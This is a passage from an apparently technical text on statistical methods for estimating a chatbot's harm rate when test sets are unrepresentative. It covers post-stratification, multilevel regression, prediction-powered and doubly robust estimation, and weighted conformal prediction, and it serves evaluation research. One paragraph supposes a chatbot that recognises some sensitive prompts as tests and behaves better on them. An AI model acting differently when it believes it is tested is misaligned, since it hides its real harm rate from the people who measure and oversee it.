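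Liu and colleagues also tried using a pilot to decide how to allocate labels among strata. When they pooled the pilot labels with the later ones, nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true value only 75 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the system. This was partly because a stratum's pilot results influenced how many more labels it received, and therefore how much those results counted in the final average.

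### Choosing the strata

Post-stratification can only correct for differences between strata, so the strata have to capture whatever made some cases more likely to enter the test. That factor was question difficulty in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*, where Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite benchmark prompts in the voices of 1,200 invented people to study how writing style affects language models. They then removed rewrites that no longer contained the information needed for the answer. The rewriting model also refused some prompts, including 21 percent of those in one benchmark of common-sense questions.

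Easy prompts may be more likely to survive this filtering, which would make the evaluated models look better than they are. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and a model gets 90 percent of the easy ones and 40 percent of the hard ones right. Its accuracy on all the prompts is 65 percent. If the filter keeps every easy prompt but only half the hard ones, the model's measured accuracy is 73 percent.

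To correct for this, Truong and colleagues averaged ten models' scores on each original prompt and sorted the prompts into ten strata by that average. They then weighted the results so that each stratum had the same share as in the original benchmark. They used ten models so that a prompt wouldn't count as hard just because one model struggled with it.

After this correction and a related one for how many rewrites each persona contributed, the average gap between the best and worst quarters of personas was 11 to 28 percentage points, depending on the benchmark. The correction assumes that, among equally difficult prompts, the rewrites that survived are no easier than the ones that didn't. It also restores the benchmark's mix of questions, which may differ from the mix of questions users ask.

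Finer strata make the assumption of equal failure rates more plausible, but each contains fewer cases. If a developer divides 1,000 prompts among 50 topics and 20 languages, each combination has one prompt on average. If all combinations are equally likely, about 37 percent will be empty. An empty stratum has no measured failure rate, so the developer must merge it with another, leave it out of the claim, or predict its rate from the rest of the data.

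Using too many strata can also make an estimate less accurate, even when none is empty. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests with 100 labels, dividing each of four task groups into ten score bins left 30 of the 40 strata with only two labels each. Using five bins per group gave a more accurate estimate.

### Multilevel regression and a poll of Xbox players

Pollsters have the same problem with small demographic groups. Many now use multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP), which replaces the raw average in each group, or cell, with a prediction from a model. In the simplest model, the log odds of an outcome are a baseline plus an effect for each characteristic, such as age or state. The model treats the state effects, for example, as draws from one normal distribution and estimates its spread. The less data a state has, the more the model pulls its estimated effect toward the average.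 The analyst then averages the predictions, weighting each by its cell's share of the population.

Wang, Rothschild and colleagues tested MRP on a very unrepresentative sample in *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*. During the last 45 days of the 2012 US presidential campaign, 345,858 people answered election questions on their Xbox game consoles. Men made up 93 percent of the sample but 47 percent of voters, and people under 30 made up 65 percent of the sample but 19 percent of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney, but he lost the election.

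Wang and colleagues divided voters into 176,256 cells by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which left about two respondents per cell. They took each cell's share of the electorate from 2008 exit polls, so they used only information available before the 2012 election. Their adjusted estimate of Barack Obama's support on the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of the result. Across the 50 states and the District of Columbia, the average error was 2.5 points.

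The best-known failure of an unrepresentative poll came in 1936, when the magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million responses by mail and predicted a landslide for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won every state except Maine and Vermont. Wang and colleagues explain that the magazine had mostly contacted its own subscribers and people with cars or telephones, who included too few Roosevelt supporters. The Xbox poll had a similar bias, but its respondents had reported their party and previous vote, which are closely related to how people vote.

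Random sampling doesn't prevent every polling failure. Konitzer, Corbett-Davies and Rothschild (2017), in *Non-Representative Surveys*, note that forecasts based on traditional representative polls had large, correlated errors in several pivotal states in 2016. Averaging over strata doesn't cancel errors that many of them share.

A chatbot developer could use MRP to predict harm rates for combinations of topic and language that the test set lacks. Suppose the baseline odds of harm are 1 to 1,000, chemistry questions multiply them by 10, and requests in Swahili multiply them by 3. The predicted harm rate for chemistry questions in Swahili is 2.9 percent. But if the model's safety training on chemistry works only in English, the true rate could be much higher. A regression with separate effects for topic and language would miss this unless the test set included such questions and the developer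 added a term for the combination.

### Adding automatic scores

Developers can also use an automatic judge to grade every case and have people label a sample. Kawano and colleagues compare several ways of combining the two, all of which assume a probability sample. The simplest ignores the judge. If y_i is the human label for case i, π_i is the chance that the case entered the sample and N is the number of cases in the population, the Horvitz-Thompson estimate is

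(1/N) Σ y_i / π_i.

Each sampled case represents 1/π_i cases in the population. If the chatbot's testers drew their 900 sensitive prompts at random from the month's 10,000 sensitive requests, each would represent 11.1 requests. The 18 failures would then represent 200 harmful replies in a million, or 0.02 percent, which matches the post-stratified estimate.

Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's average score for all cases and adds the average difference between the human and judge scores (human minus judge) in the sample, weighted by 1/π_i. Suppose a judge gives a set of conversations an average score of 70. In a simple random sample of them, the judge's average is 74 and the human average is 66. The judge's scores are 8 points too high on average in the sample, so the estimate is 70 − 8 = 62.

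We can also write this estimate as 66 + (70 − 74). The judge scored the sampled conversations 4 points above average, so the method lowers the human average by 4. A regression estimator multiplies this adjustment by a slope, λ, which measures how much human scores change when the judge's score changes by one point. If λ is 0.5, the estimate is 66 − 2 = 64. Setting λ to 1 gives prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 gives the Horvitz-Thompson estimate.

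The slope λ protects against bad predictions. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 on 34 types of task from 10 percent of a benchmark's 9,324 questions. When they used a small mathematics model's answers as the prediction, prediction-powered inference had a typical error of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.2 for the Horvitz-Thompson estimate. The regression estimator reduced λ to about a third and had an error of 8.0 points. The share of earlier models that had answered each question correctly was a better predictor, and with it prediction-powered inference and the regression estimator both had an error of 7.4 points.

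Adjusting an estimate with a judge's scores may help little if the developer has already used them to choose the sample. Liu and colleagues tested this on eight comparisons based on human preferences between chatbot answers. Estimates from samples chosen without the judge's scores had mean squared errors 7 to 62 percent higher than estimates from samples stratified by score. After stratifying into ten bins, even the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, reduced the error by only another 1.0 to 3.5 percent. They recommend starting by stratifying on the scores, sampling proportionally from each stratum, and taking a weighted average of the human labels.

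### Smoothing across domains

With 932 labels for 34 types of task, there are only about 27 labels per type. Government statisticians face the same difficulty when they estimate income in small towns from a national survey. Small-area smoothing, their usual solution, combines each area's own estimate with a prediction based on all the areas. In the standard Fay-Herriot model, the combined estimate is

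γ × (own estimate) + (1 − γ) × (prediction), with γ = σ² / (σ² + d).

Here d is the variance of the area's own estimate, and σ² measures how much the true values vary around the prediction. Suppose σ is 5 points, the area's own estimate is 50 and the prediction is 70. If the area's estimate has a standard error of 10 points, γ is 0.2 and the combined estimate is 66. If the standard error is 2 points, γ is 0.86 and the combined estimate is 53.

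Kawano and colleagues apply this model to the regression estimates and also test a version that borrows more from related domains, such as tasks in the same part of the benchmark. For deployed traffic, they use the PRISM conversations, this time with random samples. They use 6,837 human ratings, along with an AI judge and facts about each conversation such as reply length, to estimate satisfaction in 63 combinations of model and conversation type. The table shows typical errors, in percentage points of accuracy for the benchmark and in points on a 100-point scale for PRISM.

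| Estimator | Benchmark, mathematics model | Benchmark, past difficulty | PRISM, judge and conversation facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horvitz-Thompson | 8.2 | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Prediction-powered | 10.6 | 7.4 | not tested |
| Regression | 8.0 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| Smoothed regression | 7.5 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| Smoothed, using related domains | 7.2 | 5.9 | 1.7 |

Smoothing helped in every column, and on the benchmark the 95 percent intervals contained the true value 93 to 95 percent of the time. In the quarter of PRISM domains with the least precise direct estimates, smoothing cut the average interval width from 15 points to 7. Most of the improvement came from having a good prediction for each domain, since pulling the benchmark estimates towards a common average achieved little alone.

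Borrowing from related domains helped on the benchmark but not in this PRISM test, so developers need a way to choose between methods without knowing the true values. They can hold back some labels and see which method predicts them best, but the held-back averages are also noisy, which made the chosen method's error look 2.6 to 4 times its actual size. Kawano and colleagues derive a correction that brought the reported error to within 7 percent of the actual error on average.

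These results may not carry over to rare harms. The model assumes that each domain's own estimate is roughly normally distributed with a known variance. In a domain with no observed failures, the usual estimate of that variance is zero, which makes γ equal to 1. The formula then leaves the estimated harm rate at zero, even if the domain has only ten labels. A developer would need a model designed for rare counts. Smoothing can also hide an unusually dangerous domain by pulling its estimate towards those of safer domains.

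### Doubly robust estimation

Models of the outcome can fail when the test cases are unlike the target, and importance weights can fail when the tester estimates them badly. Doubly robust estimation uses both. It averages the outcome model's predictions over the target, then corrects that average with the model's errors on the test set:

E_T[μ̂(x)] + E_S[ŵ(x)(h − μ̂(x))]

Here μ̂(x) is the predicted harm rate, ŵ(x) is the estimated weight and h is the observed outcome. If the predictions are right, the errors average zero for every kind of input, so it doesn't matter what weights they get. If the weights are right, the correction removes the model's average error on the target. Under covariate shift, with r(x) as the true harm rate and w(x) as the true weight, the remaining bias is

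E_S[(ŵ(x) − w(x))(r(x) − μ̂(x))].

The bias is an average of products, and each product is zero if either of its factors is zero. In the chatbot example, suppose the outcome model predicts harm rates of 0.05 percent for ordinary requests and 1 percent for sensitive ones, when the true rates are 0.01 and 2 percent. Suppose also that the estimated weights are half the correct value for ordinary requests and twice the correct value for sensitive ones. The true overall rate is 0.0299 percent, and the table gives the expected estimates.

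| What is wrong | Outcome model only | Weights only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model | 0.0595% | 0.0299% | 0.0299% |
| Weights | 0.0299% | 0.0450% | 0.0299% |
| Both | 0.0595% | 0.0450% | 0.0597% |

When both are wrong, the doubly robust estimate can be worse than either of the others.

Confidence intervals require more than an estimate that is right on average. Guerdan and colleagues' theorem requires both the outcome model and the weights to approach the truth as the data grow, and the product of their errors to shrink faster than 1/√N, where N is the size of the target sample. This is stricter than their statement that the intervals are valid if either one is of sufficient quality. With N at 10,000, 1/√N is 0.01, so typical errors of 0.2 and 0.01 would give a product of 0.002, which is below it. Either one can therefore be fairly poor if the other is very good, but the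 theorem doesn't cover cases where one stays wrong however much data there is.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on ratings of chatbot conversations. To improve the outcome model, they prompted language models to rate each conversation as a person of a given age, race or education might, and used these ratings as an extra input for predicting human ratings. In one experiment, the source was PRISM conversations on controversial topics and the target was conversations on topics users chose. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings, so the researchers could calculate the true answer. Another experiment used real human ratings of harmfulness from the DICES dataset. Each conversation involved one kind of harm in the source and several in the target. In both experiments, the researchers removed some ratings to imitate raters who skip content.

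The table gives averages over many levels of bias and quality of simulated ratings. Errors are in points on a scale of 1 to 100 for PRISM and 1 to 4 for DICES, and coverage is for nominal 95 percent intervals.

| Method | PRISM error | PRISM coverage | DICES error | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of source ratings | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Simulated ratings only | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
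| Weights only | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| Outcome model only | 0.83 | 2% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Doubly robust, separate weight models | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights learned directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The last two rows differ in how they estimate the weights. The usual approach fits one model for the shift from source to target and another for the chance that a rater completes a rating, then divides one by the other. Small errors in the divisor can produce very large weights. Guerdan and colleagues got better results by learning the ratio directly. They had also compressed each conversation into 15 numbers to keep the weights from varying too much.

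Coverage of 86 percent is still below the intended 95 percent, even though the experiment was designed to satisfy most of the method's assumptions. Coverage reached the intended level when the simulated raters' ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ratings, but GPT-5's ratings on DICES had a correlation of only 0.43.

Double robustness also does not protect against causes of harm that are missing from the records, because the outcome model and the weights rely on the same recorded features. If the chatbot recognises some sensitive prompts as tests, as in the earlier example, an outcome model fitted to the test results would estimate a harm rate of 1.2 percent for sensitive requests instead of 2 percent, and the observed errors would not reveal the difference. Even with exact weights, the doubly robust estimate for all traffic would average 0.0219 percent instead of 0.0299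 percent.

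## Weighted conformal prediction

Weighted conformal prediction gives a range for the outcome of a single new case from the target distribution, whereas importance weighting and post-stratification estimate an average, such as the share of sensitive requests that lead to harm. The range is useful to a reviewer who is deciding what to do about one reply and needs to know how bad that reply could be. If covariate shift holds and the weights are exact, the range contains the outcome at least as often as stated, however few calibration cases there are. The usual interval around a weighted average has no such guarantee, and in the red-team example it missed the true harm rate because none of the failures had a large weight.

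The method is most useful for graded outcomes. The chatbot's replies to sensitive requests are harmless 98 percent of the time, so always predicting "harmless" gives 98 percent coverage but gives the reviewer no information about the other 2 percent. The examples here therefore use the automated grader's severity scores, which range from 0 to 100.

### The algorithm

The split version by Tibshirani and colleagues changes only how the cutoff q is chosen.

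1. Train the model and choose a nonconformity score, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. For the grader, this is the size of its error.
2. Compute the score and the importance weight w(x_i) for each of the n calibration cases.
3. Compute the weight w(x) of the new case and add up all n + 1 weights. Each case's share is its own weight divided by this total.
4. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares, starting with the smallest score. The cutoff q is the score at which the running total first reaches 1 − α.
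5. If the shares of all n calibration cases add up to less than 1 − α, set q to infinity.
6. Return every possible answer whose score would be at most q.

The new case has a share but no score, because nobody has seen its outcome yet. The method treats the missing score as infinite, which is the worst case. If the new case's share is larger than α, the cutoff is infinite and the interval includes every possible answer. With equal weights, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the procedure is ordinary split conformal prediction. Multiplying all the weights by the same constant doesn't change the shares or the interval.

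### Why the weights restore coverage

Suppose someone shows the tester all n + 1 cases with their outcomes, but shuffled, so that the tester can't tell which case is the new one. If they all came from one distribution, each would be equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to

p_T(x_i) × (the product of p_S(x_j) over all the other cases).

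The outcomes contribute the same factor whichever case is new, because the distribution of the outcome given the input is the same in source and target. Dividing by the product of p_S over all n + 1 cases leaves w(x_i) = p_T(x_i)/p_S(x_i). The probability that case i is the new one is therefore its share of the total weight. Tibshirani and colleagues call this property weighted exchangeability.

The new case's score is therefore at or below the weighted cutoff for all n + 1 scores with probability at least 1 − α. The tester can't compute that cutoff without the new score, but replacing the new score with infinity in the calculation doesn't change whether the actual score exceeds the cutoff. If the actual score is above the cutoff, raising it leaves the cutoff unchanged. Otherwise, raising it can only raise the cutoff, so the actual score is still at or below it.

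The earlier example, where a user complained about one of 20 replies, used the same arithmetic. Each of the two worst replies had a 10/38 chance of drawing the complaint. In that example, the weights depended on the unseen outcome, but here they depend only on the input, so the tester can calculate them.

Tibshirani and colleagues tried the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with a test set resampled to create a shift. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90 percent intervals covered 82.2 percent of the shifted cases on average. Coverage was 90.8 percent with the true weights and 91.0 percent with estimated ones. Weighted coverage also varied more from split to split than ordinary coverage did without a shift. The variation was almost the same with an unweighted calibration set cut to the effective sample size, so the smaller effective sample explains the increase.

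### From random requests to sensitive ones

Suppose the chatbot's developer has human ratings for the replies to 1,000 random requests, about 10 of them sensitive, and wants an interval for the reply to a new sensitive request. Sensitive requests make up all of the target and 1 percent of the source, so their weight is 100. Ordinary requests have a weight of zero. With exactly 10 sensitive calibration cases, the new case's share is

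100 / (10 × 100 + 100) = 1/11, or 9.1%.

At α = 5 percent, this share is too large, and the cutoff is infinite. At α = 10 percent, the cutoff is the largest of the 10 sensitive scores, because the other nine have a combined share of 9/11, or 82 percent, which is below the required 90 percent.

The 990 ordinary requests do not affect the result. Ordinary split conformal prediction on the 10 sensitive cases alone gives the same answer. At α = 10 percent, k = ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, and at α = 5 percent, k = ⌈11 × 0.95⌉ = 11, which is one more than the number of scores. When the weights depend only on the stratum and the target is a single stratum, weighted conformal prediction is the same as calibrating within that stratum.

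| Sensitive calibration cases | New case's share | Cutoff for 90% | Cutoff for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.1% | Infinite | Infinite |
| 10 | 9.1% | Largest score | Infinite |
| 19 | 5.0% | 18th smallest | Largest score |
| 99 | 1.0% | 90th smallest | 95th smallest |

A finite 95 percent interval requires at least 19 sensitive cases. Fewer than 1 percent of random samples of 1,000 requests contain that many, and about a third contain fewer than the nine needed for a 90 percent interval. To have a 95 percent chance of getting 19, the developer would have to rate the replies to about 2,700 random requests. Choosing 19 requests at random from the sensitive ones takes much less work.

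The method also works in the other direction, from the red-team set of 100 ordinary and 900 sensitive prompts to ordinary traffic. A new ordinary request has a weight of 9.9, just under 1 percent of the total, so a 95 percent interval is finite. Its cutoff is the 96th or 97th smallest of the 100 ordinary errors, or a sensitive error very close to it. But the guarantee is marginal, and sensitive requests make up only 1 percent of traffic, so it doesn't limit the miss rate for those requests.

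### What estimated weights cost

Testers usually have to estimate the weights. Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, show that with estimated weights ŵ the coverage is at least

1 − α − ½ E_S|ŵ(x) − w(x)|.

Pournaderi (2026), in *Sketched Calibration for Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*, adds that the estimated weights must first be rescaled to average 1 over the source. The penalty is then the total variation distance between the real target and the target the estimated weights describe. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event.

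In the red-team example, an error in the classifier's probability raised the estimated weight of ordinary prompts from 9.9 to 19.9. After rescaling, these weights correspond to traffic that is 99.5 percent ordinary instead of 99 percent, so coverage falls by at most half a percentage point. Without rescaling, the formula would put the limit on that loss at 50 points.

The same calculation works for clipped weights. Weights clipped at 5 correspond to traffic that is 98 percent ordinary, and clipping there lowers coverage by at most about 1 percentage point. Clipping at 1 could lower coverage by 8 points, because the weights then correspond to traffic that is only 91 percent ordinary.

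A tester can't calculate the penalty without the true weights. The penalty is also a worst case. In one of Pournaderi's simulations with 40 features, it averaged 14.9 points, but coverage was 93.4 percent with estimated weights and 93.8 percent with the true ones.

Lei and Candès also prove a form of double robustness for predicting how a patient would have responded to a treatment they didn't receive. Their model predicts a low and a high percentile of the outcome, such as the 5th and the 95th, and the nonconformity score measures how far the outcome falls outside that range. If the percentiles are right for every kind of patient, the range contains 90 percent of outcomes for each kind, so the cutoff is close to zero whatever the weights are. Coverage also holds if the weights are right, however bad the percentiles are.

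This theorem holds in the limit as both the training and calibration data grow, so it doesn't guarantee 90 percent coverage for a particular sample. In simulations with 1,000 patients and up to 100 features, the 95 percent intervals had almost exactly the right coverage. But the largest true weight was only twice the smallest, so the simulations are weak evidence about coverage on red-team prompts, where the ratio can be in the hundreds.

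### Remedies for poor overlap

When source and target overlap poorly, a few calibration cases hold most of the weight. Pournaderi shows that, in the worst case, no method that picks a cutoff for a given score can do better than it would with about n / E_S[w²] calibration cases. For 1,000 random requests and a sensitive target, that number is 1,000/100 = 10, the expected number of sensitive cases.

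One remedy is to cap the weights, as Laghuvarapu and colleagues do with kernel mean matching in KMM-CP. They report that the version that drops half of the target molecules reduced the coverage gap by an average of 55 percent, compared with an earlier method based on density estimates. Their results give a reduction of 19 percent for the version that keeps all the molecules.

They also prove an upper bound on the coverage error. One term grows with the remaining mismatch between the reweighted source and the target, and another shrinks as the effective sample size n̂ grows. At 95 percent confidence, the second term is about 6.2/√n̂. That is 62 percentage points when n̂ is 102, as in the red-team set, and it falls to 5 points only when n̂ reaches about 15,500. The theorem helps explain why both balance and stable weights matter, but the bound is too loose to certify a test set of ordinary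 size.

KMM-CP also leaves out the share at infinity, so it never returns an infinite interval. With 10 sensitive cases and α at 5 percent, it would use the largest of the 10 scores as the cutoff. That cutoff covers a new sensitive case only 10/11 of the time, or 91 percent, while the tester reports 95 percent.

Pournaderi's remedy is to compute the weights from a shorter description of the input, called a sketch. Suppose users' prompts are longer than the calibration prompts, but length has no effect on the grader's errors. The tester can then leave length out of the sketch, because weighting by it would reduce the effective sample size with no benefit.

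The main simulation had 40 features and 500 calibration cases. The shift was so large that full weighting left an effective sample of about one case. The sketch was a single number, the model's estimate of the combination of features that determines the outcome. The table gives the results for 90 percent intervals over 200 runs.

| Weights | Average coverage | Infinite intervals | Runs with coverage below 85% |
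|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Full | 93.1% | 37.8% | 6% |
| Full, clipped at 20 | 89.2% | 0% | 21% |
| Sketch | 92.3% | 8.0% | 7% |

Infinite intervals count as correct, which raises average coverage. With full weighting, the finite intervals covered 88.9 percent of outcomes, but the 90 percent guarantee would have been satisfied even if they had covered only 84 percent. A user who discards the infinite intervals and trusts the rest therefore no longer has a 90 percent guarantee.

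Leaving a feature out of the sketch is dangerous when that feature affects the outcome. If the sketch ignored whether a request is sensitive, every weight would be 1, and sensitive requests would get the intervals calibrated on general traffic. Pournaderi calls this leakage and proves that coverage is at least 1 − α − Δ, where Δ is the average total variation distance between the outcome distributions in source and target for cases with the same sketch. Δ is zero if the sketch contains everything that affects the outcome, or everything that differs between source and target.

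In a simulation where the shift ran along the combination of features that determines the outcome, random 10-dimensional sketches reduced coverage to 63 percent. In a harder simulation with a nonlinear outcome, a sketch with one learned dimension had 84 percent coverage, and a sketch with three had 90 percent. With three learned dimensions, 9.5 percent of the intervals were infinite, compared with 38.4 percent for full weighting.

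Pournaderi suggests using 100 labelled target cases to choose between sketches. In that simulation, the chosen method's coverage averaged 89.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.6 points and infinite intervals for 12 percent of cases. But a tester could calibrate on those 100 cases instead, which would guarantee at least 90 percent coverage on average, with a standard deviation of about 3 points and no infinite intervals. Pournaderi acknowledges that choosing between sketches may not be the better use of the labels.

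### Selection by a known rule

When a rule computed from the data picks the cases of interest, Jin and Ren's method calibrates only on cases that the rule would also have selected. This amounts to giving those cases a weight of one and the others a weight of zero. If the tester knows the n + 1 cases and that the rule selected the new one, but not which case is new, then any case the rule would have rejected cannot be the new one. The remaining cases are equally likely to be the new one.

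In the earlier example, the ten replies with the highest predicted severity are reviewed each week. If the 11th highest prediction this week is 74, the calibration replies to keep are those with a predicted severity above 74. The rule selects 1 percent of the week's 1,000 replies, so only about two of 200 calibration replies would qualify. A finite 90 percent interval requires nine, so the developer would need about 900 calibration replies to expect that many.

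Jin and Ren call the resulting guarantee selection-conditional coverage. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most the average of 1/(1 + r), where r is the number of calibration cases kept. A random tie-breaking step makes coverage exactly 1 − α.

Another common target is the false coverage rate, the expected share of selected cases whose intervals miss the true value. Jin and Ren point out that controlling this rate gives no protection when there is only one new case. If a rule selects that case 5 percent of the time and the interval is wrong whenever it does, coverage given selection is zero, but the false coverage rate is only 5 percent because the share of misses is counted as zero when nothing is selected.

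### Many groups at once

Developers may want valid intervals for medical questions, legal questions and each language they support. If the groups don't overlap, they can compute a separate cutoff for each one. Vovk and colleagues introduced this method in 2003 as Mondrian conformal prediction. Jin and Ren's method reduces to it when there is one new case and the selection rule treats that case like the calibration cases.

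When groups overlap, a simple solution is to give each case the largest cutoff of any group it belongs to. If the cutoff is 12 points for medical questions and 20 for requests in Swahili, a medical question in Swahili gets 20. Every medical question then has an interval at least as wide as the medical cutoff requires, and the same is true for requests in Swahili, so both groups keep their coverage. Medical questions in Swahili have no guarantee of their own, and if they are a small part of both groups, their intervals could miss nearly every time.

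Even when each group has its own coverage guarantee, some groups can still fall well below the target. With 19 calibration cases and a 90 percent target, there is about an 8 percent chance that the tester's draw of calibration cases gives long-run coverage below 80 percent. A developer with 50 such groups should expect about four of them to have coverage that low, without knowing which.

### Fixed weights for gradual change

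When nobody can estimate the importance weights, the tester can fix weights in advance according to how relevant each case seems. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give calibration case i a weight w_i between 0 and 1 and the new case a weight of 1. They prove, without any assumption about the distribution, that the loss of coverage is at most

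Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i).

Here d_i is the total variation distance between the full data sequence and the same sequence with case i and the new case swapped. If the cases are independent and t is the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case, d_i is at most 2t − t².

Suppose a chatbot's traffic changes gradually. The developer has 500 recent replies whose distribution is at a distance of 0.01 from today's, and 500 older ones at a distance of 0.2. With equal weights, coverage could fall by as much as 19 percentage points. Giving the older replies a weight of 0.05 reduces this limit to 3.6 points, and leaving them out reduces it to 2.0.

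A common choice is to multiply the weight by a constant factor for each step back in time. With a factor of 0.99, the calibration weights add up to at most 99, so the new case's share is at least 1 percent. With a factor of 0.9, they add up to at most 9, so the new case's share is at least 10 percent and a 95 percent interval is infinite however long the record. On Australian electricity data, ordinary 90 percent intervals contained far fewer than 90 percent of outcomes for a long stretch, while intervals with fixed weights stayed close to the target.

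If the data are exchangeable, fixed weights keep the coverage guarantee, but wrong importance weights can lose it even where equal weights would have kept it. When the data aren't exchangeable, the tester can't observe the distances d_i and has to assume that they are small. Barber and colleagues show that it is enough for the nonconformity scores to stay similar, so a change of topic does no harm if it doesn't affect the grader's errors.

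The assumption suits gradual change much better than deliberate selection. The distance between random traffic and sensitive requests is 0.99, so d_i could be as high as 0.9999 and the limit on lost coverage would be meaningless. The theorem, as Angelopoulos and colleagues state it, also requires that no calibration case has a larger weight than the new one, so a tester can't use it to count a few especially relevant cases many times.

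*Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends this approach to losses other than a missed answer, such as the share of harmful passages a filter lets through. For a loss between 0 and B, a change in distribution can raise the expected loss by at most B times the total variation distance, so the allowance is the same weighted sum multiplied by B.

### Systems that choose their own data

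A red-team program may use the results so far to decide which prompt to try next. The target distribution then depends on the calibration data, and a single weight function can't describe the shift.

If the program makes only one such choice, the tester can still compute the shares. For each of the n + 1 cases, the tester calculates the probability that the program would have chosen that case after seeing the other n, then divides it by the case's probability under the source. Fannjiang and colleagues did this in 2022 for designing biological molecules, where a model fitted to earlier measurements is used to choose what to measure next.

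If every prompt depends on the ones before it, the order of all the cases matters. For weighted exchangeable data, the general theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues requires summing a product of weights over every possible ordering, and 20 cases have about 2.4 quintillion orderings. Prinster and colleagues proved in 2024 that conformal prediction extends in principle to any joint distribution, and they derived workable algorithms for some systems that collect their own data.

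All of these methods require the probability that the system would have made each choice. A developer can log this probability when a program samples its next prompt at random, but a human red-teamer following a hunch has none to report.

### Reweighting towards deletion requests

Weighted conformal prediction could in principle turn a guarantee for a reference set, like the one FROC uses, into a guarantee for the records people ask to delete. The weight for each kind of record would be its frequency among deletion requests divided by its frequency in the reference set.

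A company can estimate the numerator from past requests if it can legally keep enough information about them and future requests will be similar. It also needs enough reference cases that resemble the deleted records. A finite 95 percent interval requires 19 comparable cases, so if one reference case in 100,000 is comparable to a given person's records, the company would need about 1.9 million reference cases to expect 19 comparable ones.

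Even perfect weights would fail after approximate unlearning, because the model trained on the deleted records but not on the reference cases, which violates the covariate shift assumption. If a chatbot guesses 1 percent of every kind of reference address, every weighted average is also 1 percent, even if the chatbot repeats 40 percent of the deleted addresses. The company could record whether the model had trained on each address, but then no reference case would match the deleted ones, and the only valid interval would be infinite. Retraining from scratch avoids this problem because the new model has trained on neither group.

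For approximate unlearning, the company would need reference cases that the model had learned and then unlearned. It could plant invented records in the training data and later delete them together with the real ones, using the same method. The score would measure how much of each record the model still reveals. Suppose the company plants 1,000 records, 5 percent of them about public figures, who make 40 percent of the requests. Each planted record about a public figure then has a weight of 8 and each of the others 0.63, so the effective sample size is about 279. A new request from a public figure would carry 0.8 percent of the total weight, which is below 1 percent, so even a 99 percent limit would be finite.

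This works only if the model behaves the same way on planted and real records, and if the recorded features explain who asks for deletion. If someone asks because the chatbot has just repeated their address, the outcome has selected them, and weights based on their occupation can't correct for that.

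## Selection that the records do not explain

Outcomes can select test cases as well as deletion requests. Suppose the chatbot's testers take their sensitive prompts from conversations that employees saved during the month. Employees tended to save conversations that went wrong, so a request that led to harm was five times as likely to enter the test set as a harmless request on the same topic. The harm rate among the sensitive test prompts is then

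(5 × 2%) / (5 × 2% + 98%) = 9.3%

instead of 2 percent. Post-stratification gives this rate the right share of traffic, but the total is still wrong:

0.99 × 0.01% + 0.01 × 9.3% = 0.10%.

The true rate is 0.03 percent.

The other corrections rely on the same records, so they fail too. Importance weighting gives every sensitive prompt a weight of 0.0111, whether or not it led to harm, and the estimate is again 0.10 percent. A doubly robust estimate is no better, because its outcome model also learns the 9.3 percent rate from the test set.

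When selection depends on something the records omit, weighted conformal prediction still counts large and small prediction errors in the wrong proportions. If employees save too many bad replies, the intervals are wider than necessary. Saving too few is more dangerous because the intervals are then too narrow. Suppose reviewers skip disturbing conversations, so the tenth of replies with the largest errors are only a fifth as likely as the others to enter a large calibration set. A nominal 90 percent interval then covers about 83 percent of new cases.

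The covariance between harm and selection determines the bias. Part of that covariance comes from differences between recorded groups, and the rest arises within them. Weighting by group removes only the part between groups, which was less than half of the gap in Pan and Pan's arithmetic test.

### Different explanations for the same results

The testers see a harm rate of 9.3 percent among their sensitive prompts. The table shows five situations that would produce that rate, assuming a rate of 0.01 percent for ordinary requests.

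| Chance of selection, harmful compared with harmless | True rate, sensitive requests | True rate, all traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times as high | 2.0% | 0.03% |
| Twice as high | 4.9% | 0.06% |
| Equal | 9.3% | 0.10% |
| Half as high | 17% | 0.18% |
| A fifth as high | 34% | 0.35% |

Every row implies about 83 failures among the 900 sensitive prompts, so the results cannot be evidence for one row over another. Testing more prompts from the same source would only make the 9.3 percent estimate more precise. A perfect match between the test set and traffic on topic, language and length would not rule out any of the five situations either.

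Medical researchers face the same difficulty when they compare patients who received a drug with those who didn't. If doctors gave the drug only to people in critical condition and didn't record that condition, the drug will look worse than it is. Jin, Ren and Candès (2021) point out in *Sensitivity Analysis of Individual Treatment Effects* that no one can test from the data whether the recorded features explain who got the treatment.

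The company tested 900 of the month's 10,000 sensitive requests and found 83 failures. Without an assumption about how those 900 were selected, any number of the other 9,100 could also be failures, so the failure rate for all 10,000 could be anywhere from 0.8 to 92 percent.

### Assuming a limit on hidden selection

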